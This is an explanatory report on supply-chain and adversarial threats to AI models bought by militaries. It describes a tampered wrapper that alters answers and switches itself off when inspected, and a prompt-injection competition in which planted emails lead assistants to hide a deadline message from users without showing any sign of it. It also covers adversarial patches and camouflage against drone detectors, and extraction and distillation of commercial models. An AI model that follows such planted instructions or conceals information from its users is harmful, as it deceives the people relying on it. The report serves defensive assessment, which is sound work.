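HMACₖ is a fingerprint that only someone with the secret key k can calculate. SHA-256 is a standard fingerprint that anyone can calculate. N removes comments and spare spaces from the wrapper's code, so changing them does not affect the result. If both equations hold, the wrapper alters the answer. If someone has deleted the marker or edited the code, the answer goes out unchanged. An investigator who modifies the wrapper to study it may therefore switch off the behaviour they are looking for.

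Arif and colleagues tried this with 15 models, including some they could access only through an API. For comparison, they ran clean files, a readable condition in the configuration file alone, and a marker in the wrapper alone. The two-part check gave the intended result every time, as expected of ordinary code that does not depend on the model. The altered text remained in the final output 90% to 100% of the time. They also posted a demonstration on Hugging Face and GitHub without triggering an automated security warning.

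The alterations were deliberately harmless. Inserting a banner, changing a disclaimer and adding emphasis always worked. Reordering recommendations worked about 17% of the time and reordering sources about 0.5%, largely because few answers contained a suitable list.

The team then tried four defences: scanning the configuration file, scanning the wrapper, filtering prompts and answers, and signing the weights but not the files around them. The attack still succeeded between 66% and 82% of the time. It is unclear why signing the weights would lower the success rate at all, since the altered files were not signed. The paper attributes such differences to formatting and filtering only in general terms, so these percentages deserve less confidence than its account of how the attack works. Signing the wrapper and configuration files together with the weights, and checking them all whenever the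 system runs, would block later tampering.

The method is harder for an outsider to use, because the key k never appears in the published files and someone has to put it on the machine where the system runs. A contractor who installs the software could do this easily, but a stranger who uploads a tampered package would need another way to get the key onto the machine.

The detector has similar files. Its model identifies each class of vehicle by number, and a short configuration file translates the numbers into names, such as 7 into "launcher". Swapping two lines in that file would label every launcher a lorry without changing the model's weights. Any test with pictures of launchers would expose the swap, but a more careful attacker could make it take effect only when the drone's coordinates fall within one district.

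### Insiders

Someone who works for the vendor or a subcontractor may be able to make these changes using the access their job requires. An annotator can mislabel images, a training engineer can add a folder of them, and a release engineer can replace the weights just before the vendor signs the package. An administrator at the hosting company can edit the configuration. Insiders may also know which tests the model must pass.

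The main US guidance on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, and it tells them to protect data against insiders from the moment they receive it. The analyst writing for AFCEA recommends that developers give only vetted people access to the model's code and data, and log what those people do.

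Vetting is probably weakest at the start of the supply chain. Engineers on a classified network hold security clearances, but the volunteers who maintain a free software library usually do not, and neither do most commercial annotators. There appears to be no public case of an insider altering a model that a military bought, so the concern is based on what insiders could do.

### Hashes and signatures

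As a basic check, the buyer compares the cryptographic hash of the delivered file with the published one, as with the image datasets. The hash function SHA-256, for example, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one weight in the detector gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

This comparison is useless if the attacker can replace the published hash as well, and a digital signature deals with that problem. The vendor keeps a private key secret and gives the buyer a matching public key. Write H(F) for the hash of a file F. The vendor computes a signature s:

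s = Sign(private key, H(F))

The buyer hashes the received file and uses the vendor's public key to check the hash against the vendor's signature. The check succeeds only if the file is identical to the one that was signed and the signer had the matching private key, so it fails if someone swaps the detector's weights between the vendor and the classified network.

A valid signature proves only that a file has not changed since someone signed it. If an engineer puts a backdoor in the detector before the vendor signs the file, the signature will still be valid. NCSC-NZ gives the same warning in its advice on data, where it says that these checks do not cover changes made before publication.

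The signature also has to cover every file that affects the output, including adapters, architecture, configuration and wrapper. Arif and colleagues propose a small program that checks the wrapper against a trusted hash each time the system runs and logs which version produced each answer. In their tests, the program added less than 0.5% to the running time. A buyer who uses the detector through an API receives no model file to hash.

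### Build records and dataset lineage

To find tampering that happened before the final signature, a buyer needs records of the earlier steps. Each person or machine that works on the detector signs an entry giving the hash of what came in, the hash of what went out and a description of the work. A reviewer then checks that what left step i is what entered step i + 1:

H(outᵢ) = H(inᵢ₊₁)

If the contractor's entry lists a different hash for the base model than the laboratory published, either someone swapped the file in transit or the contractor downloaded an imitation with a similar name.

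Dataset lineage applies the same idea to training data. NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. Whoever changes the data signs the change, and even cropping an image gets its own entry. Before each training run, a program should check the database's certificate and abandon the run if the check fails. For the detector, the ledger could show that one annotator changed 90 labels from "launcher" to "lorry" in a single night. But it would show no change if the annotator had labelled the launchers "lorry" from the start.

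Records of this kind are reliable only if the people who write them are honest. An engineer who controls the training machine can add a folder of poisoned images and leave it out of the entry, and the hashes will still match from step to step. A second party could check for this by repeating the work from the recorded inputs. NCSC-NZ recommends a version of this check, the reproducible build, in which a user assembles the model from its components and compares the hash with the developer's.

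This works well for packaging. It rarely works exactly for training, because runs spread over many processors seldom produce identical weights. Repeating the training of a large language model would also be far too expensive, but repeating the fine-tuning of a small detector may be affordable. The two versions would not need to match, because the buyer could use the repeated one, which would not have been trained on the engineer's unrecorded images.

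### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, base models and software used to build an AI system. In May 2026 a G7 working group led by Italy and Germany published minimum contents for such a list (G7, 2026), grouped into seven clusters (Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). The document is voluntary (Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), and France's cybersecurity agency expects it to change as the technology does (ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

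CISA's broader *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) followed on 29 July. It applies to all software, including AI, although the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that AI systems may need further entries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* recommends that organisations buying software ask for SBOMs. Vendors have to supply them only if the law or a contract requires it.

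The list is most useful after tampering is discovered. When researchers find that someone tampered with a version of an AI library, a buyer with complete lists can look up which of its systems contain that version instead of having to ask every vendor. The list does not show that any component is safe, and a vendor can list only what it knows. A vendor that builds the report assistant on another company's language model can name the model, but probably can't identify the data used to train it.

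The table shows what each check would do for the detector.

| Tampering | Hash or signature | Signed build records | Dataset lineage | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights after the vendor signs them | Reveals the swap | Reveal the swap | No help | Reveals it only if the list includes hashes |
| The contractor downloads an imitation of the base model | Reveals it if the contractor checks the laboratory's signature | Show a mismatched hash | No help | May show the wrong name or hash |
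| Someone edits the list of vehicle classes after delivery | Reveals it if the signature covers that file | Reveal it if they cover that file | No help | Usually no help |
| An annotator changes "launcher" to "lorry" | No help | No help | Shows who changed the labels | No help |
| An engineer trains on unrecorded images before signing | No help | Help only if someone repeats the step | No help | No help |
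| An image was already poisoned when the developer collected it | No help | No help | Traces its source once someone finds it | Shows which systems used the dataset |

### What a vendor can truthfully say about web data

None of these checks would find poison that was already in the data when the developer collected them. With a curated dataset, the developer can at least compare each file with the curator's hash. NSA and its partners point out that a general web crawl has no curator and no original version to compare with. The earliest hash the developer can offer for a crawled page is the one it made when it copied the page.

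Reading a sample does not solve the problem either. Suppose that the text behind Souly and colleagues' largest model came to 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. Someone who reads n of them at random will meet at least one poisoned document with probability

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ

Reading 10,000 documents gives about a 1% chance of coming across a poisoned one. A 95% chance would require reading about 3.1 million, and the reader would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

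The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker with one site, but offers much less protection against the Pravda network, which has many. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, cast doubt on how much this helps.

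A vendor can truthfully state where and when it collected its data, that its copy has not changed since, which filters it applied and how well they performed in tests, but not that the data contain no poison. The agencies' wording allows for this limit. They advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data are free from "known compromised data", and they describe filtering at this scale as a best-effort endeavour.

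The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a vendor that searches less thoroughly will find fewer problems. The agencies also want vendors to provide test results for their filters where possible. These would be more informative to a buyer, especially if the vendor planted poisoned documents and counted how many got through. The analyst writing for AFCEA would go further and treat an AI tool as unusable if the customer cannot validate its data sources and their protection, or verify the model's security. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude almost every commercial language model that militaries now use.

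## Inputs that make a purchased model fail

An adversary can make a detector miss a launcher by changing what the drone photographs, even if the detector has unpoisoned training data, valid signatures and complete build records. The resulting image is an adversarial example, meaning an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong.

### How a small change causes a large error

During training, the developer's program adjusts the weights w and leaves the images alone. An attacker does the reverse, keeping w fixed and adjusting the image x. Write δ for the change to the image, y for the right answer and ε for the most that any single pixel value may change. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

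maximise L(f(x + δ; w), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the picture looking normal to a person. This formulation goes back at least to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) credits as one of the foundations of the field.

A very simple model shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose the score for "launcher" is a sum of 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.001 off the score, and together they take off

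1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

If the detector reports a launcher whenever the score is above zero, an image that scored 0.9 now scores −0.1 and the detector no longer reports the launcher. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. A detector that works well with a noisy camera can therefore still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger. Real detectors are not linear, but they are roughly linear over small changes, and a drone image has far more than 1,000 pixel values.

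### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker with white-box access can calculate in one pass how the score responds to every pixel, change the pixels slightly in the direction that worsens the score most, and repeat.

An attacker with only black-box access has to use queries to estimate how the model's output responds to changes in each pixel. A colour image 640 pixels square has about 1.2 million values, so testing them one at a time would take about 1.2 million queries. Practical attacks instead change many pixels at once and keep the changes that bring the model closer to an error. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) cites an attack on aerial detectors that uses differential evolution, an algorithm that repeatedly recombines the better candidates from a pool. A vendor can make such attacks harder by limiting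 queries or withholding confidence scores, and an outsider cannot query the copy on a classified network.

An attacker can avoid querying the target by building the adversarial example on a substitute model and then using it on the real one. This works because an adversarial example made against one model tends to fool others, a property called transferability. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), the first physical camouflage against vehicle detectors relied on such a substitute. The attacker trained a network to predict how a paint pattern would change the detector's score, then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. An attacker can also extract a substitute from a commercial model's answers, as the next section explains, but developers often publish a model similar enough to use instead.

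The linear model also gives a rough idea of when transfer works. Suppose the substitute's 1,000 weights have the same size as the target's, and a share q of them have the same sign. A change built on the substitute then lowers the target's score by

2q − 1

The attacker gets the full shift of 1.0 if every sign matches, 0.8 if 90% match, and zero if half match. Fine-tuning that barely changes most of a public model's weights would therefore give little protection, whereas training a different model on different data might give a lot.

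### Rehearsing on a public relative

A model on public sale gives an adversary somewhere to test an attack before using it. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, measured how well this works against commercial models that read images. The team, from ETH Zurich, had no access to those models' weights. They altered each photograph using several CLIP models, which are public and turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. For an original photograph and a target image t, they looked for the altered image x that would

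maximise Sim(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + … + Sim(fₖ(x), fₖ(t)), with every pixel value within 8/255 of the original

Here f₁ to fₖ are the CLIP models, and Sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are. The limit is about 3% of the brightness range.

Researchers made 90 altered images from photographs of ten celebrities and asked four models who was in them. Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the researchers had chosen in 22% to 54%. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so the researchers left them out of this test. They included both models in another test, which used eight photographs of well-known historical events altered to resemble the phrase "fake news". GPT 5.4 called the event fake in 67.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Images with prominent text were harder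 to attack, probably because the models could still read the words.

Zhang and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds. A real attacker could try several versions of an attack through an API or a private account and use only one that worked. If a military runs the same model as the public, a successful test would be good evidence that the attack will also work on the military's copy.

Other attacks transfer less well. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) digitally added patches to the hulls of explosive-laden drone boats to hide them from a harbour camera. When the attacker had the detector's weights, the patch hid the boat in 18% of attempts on a small detector and 23% on a large one. Patches built on a different-sized model from the same family succeeded 18% to 29% of the time, but only 5% to 8% of the time against a detector with a different architecture.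 Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images, so the exact figures mean little, although one would expect the drop across architectures. None of 420 attempts made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. Zhang and colleagues also found it easier to hide a subject's identity than to substitute a chosen one.

The ETH Zurich attack probably did better because it could alter the whole picture and had to fool several substitute models at once. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that image models of different designs learn similar low-level features, which their attack targets.

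Fine-tuning a model for military use changes its later behaviour more than the internal features it shares with the public original. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) and *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) both describe attacks on the internal features of public image models rather than on any particular task. The altered images disrupted several tasks built on those models, including classification and segmentation. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker can download the public model but knows nothing about what a customer has done with it, and the altered images are meant to work even after fine-tuning. A contractor who builds a vehicle detector on a downloaded model should assume that some attacks on the original will carry over.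 How many would survive extensive training on drone images is unknown, and there seems to be no public measurement for a fielded military detector.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, go further, arguing that attackers can always construct examples that transfer across all existing foundation models (large general-purpose models), which could defeat any fine-tuning or guardrails, and that militaries may therefore need their own models. The claim about all models is too strong, given Reifschneider's single-digit rates and the finding cited by Zhang and colleagues that images designed to break a model's safety rules transfer unreliably. But the proposal for separate military models doesn't depend on that claim, because training one separately would deprive an adversary of a similar public model to practise on, even if some attacks still transferred. A separate model would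 also be expensive and might perform worse than the commercial one. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that it would still make mistakes and that an adversary who could observe its outputs might still extract information from it.

A private copy of a commercial model is a cheaper middle option. The adversary can no longer test an attack on the exact version in use, but can still develop and practice it on the public one.

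### Patches and camouflage seen from above

An enemy who wants to fool the vehicle detector usually has to change the scene with paint, printed panels or netting, because they cannot edit the drone's images. DARPA, the US military's research agency, includes physical patches among the dangers its SABER programme is meant to assess, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

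A patch covers only part of the image, but the attacker can change that part as much as the printer allows. It also has to work from angles and heights that the attacker does not control. Designers therefore choose the patch P that gives the lowest average detection score over many simulated views v:

minimise the average over v of score(v, P)

Shrestha and colleagues designed 2-metre decals for vehicle roofs and tested them in simulated drone images. Against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, the decals' success rate when viewed from nearly overhead fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 18% at 30 to 40 metres and under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. A success often meant that the model outlined less of the vehicle rather than missing it completely.

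Detectors, which draw boxes as the hypothetical system does, were barely affected. The decals made them miss 3% to 7% of vehicles, compared with 1% to 5% for an ordinary decal of the same size. Woo and Lee's results also show that raw success rates can overstate what optimising a pattern adds. On clean images, their aerial car detector had a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) of 56%. An optimised roof patch reduced it to 6%, but a random pattern in the same place also reduced it, to 20%.

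Printing the patch introduces another test. Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances equivalent to roughly 12 to 49 metres at full size. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. That still allows a true success rate p of up to about 13%, the value at which 21 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

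(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05

The decals hardly worked on detectors in simulation either, so the result is little help in estimating how much of their effect is lost in printing. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against citing the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

Results with real cars look better for the attacker. Woo and Lee reproduce measurements that they credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, in which a camera photographed printed patches from about 40 metres up. A patch on the car's roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Strips laid on the ground around the car reduced it to between 43% and 75%, although the strips had been the stronger attack in Woo and Lee's digital tests. These figures don't show how often the detector missed the car. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018.

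Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle gives the attacker more area for the pattern. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% with patterned film on a 1:18-scale vehicle. In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), a simulated camouflage pattern reduced detection accuracy at every height from 12 to 30 metres. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found, also in simulation, that camouflage works better from steeper angles, where the wheels are out of view. Drones often look down from such angles, which helps the attacker, although the drones' height does not.

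The table brings these measurements together. The last column mixes different measures, so its rows are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Height or angle | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated roof decal, segmentation model | 19–30 m, near vertical | 69% success |
| The same | 50–63 m, near vertical | 3.6% success |
| The same | More than 60° off vertical | 0% success |
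| Shrestha and colleagues, printed decal on die-cast models, detector | Equivalent to about 20–50 m, near vertical | 0 of 21 |
| Woo and Lee, crediting Du and colleagues, printed roof patch on real cars | About 40 m | Confidence falls to 20–34% of normal |
| *ComplicitSplat*, simulated camouflage | 12–30 m | Average precision falls by 0.19–0.30 |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, film on a 1:18-scale vehicle | Various | 66–73% success |

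Patches work less well outdoors for several reasons. The camera blurs away any detail finer than a pixel, and in Shrestha and colleagues' example each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a 2-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide. The same decal also has to work on every flight. When they designed a patch for a single image and ignored printing limits, it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, but the printable decal that had to work on every image erased 3%. Woo and Lee suggest that ground strips lose more effectiveness than roof patches because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint shift them relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* attributes its own drop in success mainly to differences between the simulator and the real scene.

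*VFACamou* (2026), a paper on clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones, also identifies continuous changes in scale and viewpoint as a central difficulty. A patch that hides the launcher in one frame may not hide it in the next. This is somewhat reassuring for a buyer whose drones fly high or circle a target, but less so for one whose drones fly low and make a single pass.

An enemy may not need adversarial patterns to fool a detector. Reifschneider notes that Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies aboard attack boats to make them look crewed. Such disguises require no knowledge of the model, and they can make it label a target as harmless, which none of the 420 patches did. A decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, instead gives the detector a false target and draws attention away from the real one.

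### Instructions hidden in a document

The report assistant is vulnerable to a different attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because a language model receives its standing instructions, the officer's question and the retrieved reports as one stretch of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates instructions from material to be read. Unlike the false documents discussed earlier, which mislead the assistant about facts, an injected document changes what the assistant does. For example, an enemy press release could contain a hidden instruction to leave one district out of the morning summary.

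*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. In one task, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and tries to make the assistant mark an important deadline message as read and omit it from the summary. In most tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant's final answer also gave the user no sign of it.

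The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Some attack strategies worked on several model families, but none of the 95 successful attacks on an open-weight Qwen model that the organisers released transferred to a closed model.

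Even the lower rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. At 8.5%, eight would be enough. Attempts are not truly independent, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition. But participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and got immediate feedback. An enemy writing attacks for an assistant on a classified network would have neither, and would rehearse on the public version of the model instead.

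Newer tests give higher figures. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in synthetic compliance documents and measured average success rates of 84% to 90% on three small open-weight models, 56% on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks meant to suppress information succeeded only 5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, which is encouraging for a summarising assistant. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 15% to 20% of attacked runs were compromised on average, depending on how the researchers judged success. The attacks also made models worse at their real task, with GPT-4o-mini's completion rate falling from 77.5% to 62.6%.

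These rates don't measure the same thing, because the competition counted every attempt, including people's failed experiments, while the other two used attacks prepared in advance. The gap between models within *When the Spec Sheet Lies* is more useful to a buyer. A contractor who chooses a small open-weight model because it can run on an isolated network may be choosing one that follows planted instructions most of the time.

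### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training builds attacks into the training process. At each step the developer looks for the most damaging permitted change to each image, then adjusts the weights to get the altered image right:

minimise over w the sum over i of [the largest L(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ) with every |δ| ≤ ε]

If finding each change takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The model usually does somewhat worse on ordinary images, and it resists mainly the kinds of change it was trained on. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training on realistic patches on and around vehicles as well as small pixel changes. A buyer who has the weights can train a small detector this way, but an API customer has to rely on the vendor.

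Filters are meant to remove the attack before it reaches the model. For images, Shrestha and colleagues list methods that smooth out suspicious regions or find a patch and paint over it, along with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions about the patch. They tested none of these, but suspect that printable decals would be harder to find than the sharper digital patches researchers usually use to test filters. A filter may also erase genuine markings that an analyst needs. Text filters look for instructions in material that should contain only information, which is difficult in a military setting because real orders and reports are full of instructions. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted to defences with a reported attack success rate of zero and got past them.

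When a system compares its sensors, an enemy has to fool more than one of them. In Reifschneider's harbour scenario, a patch that hides a boat from the camera leaves a radar track with no matching camera detection, which can trigger an alarm. A disguised boat gets past that check, so Reifschneider added another that compares the camera's label with how quickly the boat is closing on the port. It flagged 94% to 95% of simulated attacks in which a boat labelled as recreational turned and headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles. A check on speed alone caught about 12% of these attacks.

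An attacker who knows about the check can approach at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, a boat closes at only 20 × cos 60°, or 10 knots, just under the limit of 10.9. The two checks together caught 27% of attacks made this way. If the boat turned straight for the port in the last nautical mile, the checks caught 92% but gave about half a minute's warning. The detour slows the attacker, who needs at least 31 minutes from 6 nautical miles out to stay below the closing limit.

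The two checks raised false alarms in 4.9% of harmless encounters overall and 12.3% of those with recreational boats. The evaluation also used ships' own position broadcasts instead of radar. A parked launcher has no motion to check, though a thermal camera or a second drone at another angle might help. Woo and Lee suggest comparing successive video frames, which costs less than a new sensor but still relies on the same camera.

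For the report assistant, the most dependable defence is to limit what it can do. If it has no means of sending email, instructions in a document cannot make it send one. A contractor can give it read-only access to the report store, require an officer's approval before any action with consequences, and keep public news separate from classified reports. These limits remove some of the reasons for buying an assistant, and officers who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Dziemian and colleagues note that activity logs can in principle reveal an injection but are often too long for a person to inspect.

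Such limits also don't protect the summary itself, because an assistant that is only allowed to write can still leave out a district. The contractor could have the assistant summarise each report separately before combining the results, so that one document has less influence over how it treats the others. This takes more computation and may miss connections between reports. An officer could also check a sample of summaries against the originals, though this would use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

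## Extracting a model or its training data through its answers

A model's answers depend on its weights, so anyone who can query the model can learn something about the weights. With enough answers, an adversary can calculate some of them, train another model to behave the same way, or find out what the training data contained.

### Calculating the weights of a small model

Suppose the vehicle detector passes each object it finds to a small filter. From two rescaled measurements, the object's length x₁ and its speed x₂, the filter estimates the probability p that the object is a launcher. A common choice for this job is a logistic model, with weights w₁, w₂ and b:

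p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The odds are p divided by 1 − p, and taking their logarithm removes the exponential:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The log-odds are linear in the weights, so every answer gives the attacker one linear equation. There are three unknowns, and three queries are enough to find them:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
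| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

The weights are therefore b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −0.5. The attacker can now calculate, without querying the filter, that it returns 0.62 for (1, 1).

A logistic model with d inputs has d + 1 weights, so extracting it takes d + 1 queries. Each query must give an equation that does not follow from the others, as the third would if the three points above lay on one line. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out that queries need not describe anything real, so a query can describe an object with no length.

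The survey credits this equation-solving attack to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, and attacked them as an outsider would. Copying two logistic models on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack lasted two and a half minutes. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no such equations to solve, so the team used the confidence value returned with each answer to identify the branch it came from. Copying two trees this way took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input tested.

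The method does not extend easily to large models. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, it takes one to four queries per weight, and the attacker has to know the architecture. A detector with 50 million weights would take 50 to 200 million queries, if the equations could be solved at all.

### What a language model's scores reveal

In 2024 a team largely from Google DeepMind calculated part of a commercial language model in a similar way. The attack works on the model's last step, which multiplies a list of numbers g, summarising the text so far, by a table of weights W. The list has h entries, where h is called the hidden dimension. The table has one row for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the result is a list of l scores for the possible next tokens:

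z = W g

The model turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. Since h is much smaller than l, the scores cannot all vary independently. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, h is 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then the third score equals the sum of the first two for any g, as in (2, 1, 3) or (0, 4, 4). Someone who collected enough of these lists would notice that only two of the scores vary independently and conclude that h is 2.

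Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) by sending more than h random prompts and counting how many of the resulting score lists were independent. Computers round their numbers, which makes the count inexact, so they looked for the point where the contribution of each further direction dropped sharply. For five of six open-weight models, the method's estimate of h was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

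The attacker can also use the same data to recover the last layer, W, multiplied by an unknown h by h matrix G. More queries cannot determine G, because WG multiplied by G⁻¹g gives exactly the same scores as W multiplied by g.

Commercial APIs did not return full score lists, but customers could reconstruct them from some APIs that returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work, and the team deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to block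 the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack recovers only a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, with h = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. The weights that determine g are all in the other 98%. Carlini and colleagues list several obstacles to recovering more, including the attention layers that language models use and the limited precision of the scores. The result is mainly of historical interest for a military buyer, although it showed that a vendor can give away details of a model that the vendor deliberately left out of its documentation.

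### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Distillation avoids these obstacles because it does not try to recover the weights. A developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. Write s(x; v) for the student, with its own weights v. Training looks for the v that makes this total small:

L(s(x₁; v), f(x₁; w)) + … + L(s(xₙ; v), f(xₙ; w))

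This is the usual training loss, with the teacher's answer in place of the labeled one. The teacher's weights w affect the loss only through its answers, so the student can have a different architecture and far fewer weights. The student may match the teacher on the kinds of questions the developer asked and differ from it on all others.

Companies routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils larger Gemini models into cheaper, faster Gemini Flash models. Distillation becomes a form of extraction when the original model's owner has not agreed to it.

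*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, lists other ways a developer can use a teacher. These include collecting the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, and having it clean training data or grade the student's work. A teacher that only grades gives the student no answers to copy, but it still passes on some of its judgement, and the student may learn to solve problems in ways the teacher would not have.

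### The campaigns reported in 2026

OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models as early as January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The first detailed figures came a year later in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. A later Anthropic disclosure added Alibaba, as SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* records. (SCSP is the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group.)

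| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million (April to June 2026) | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

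The US government made the same accusation on 8 September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names these four companies as well as StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

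The attributions come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and other technical traces, and that other firms had in some cases seen the same actors. Even SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, says the counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. The government's account lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The entry makes sense only if the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

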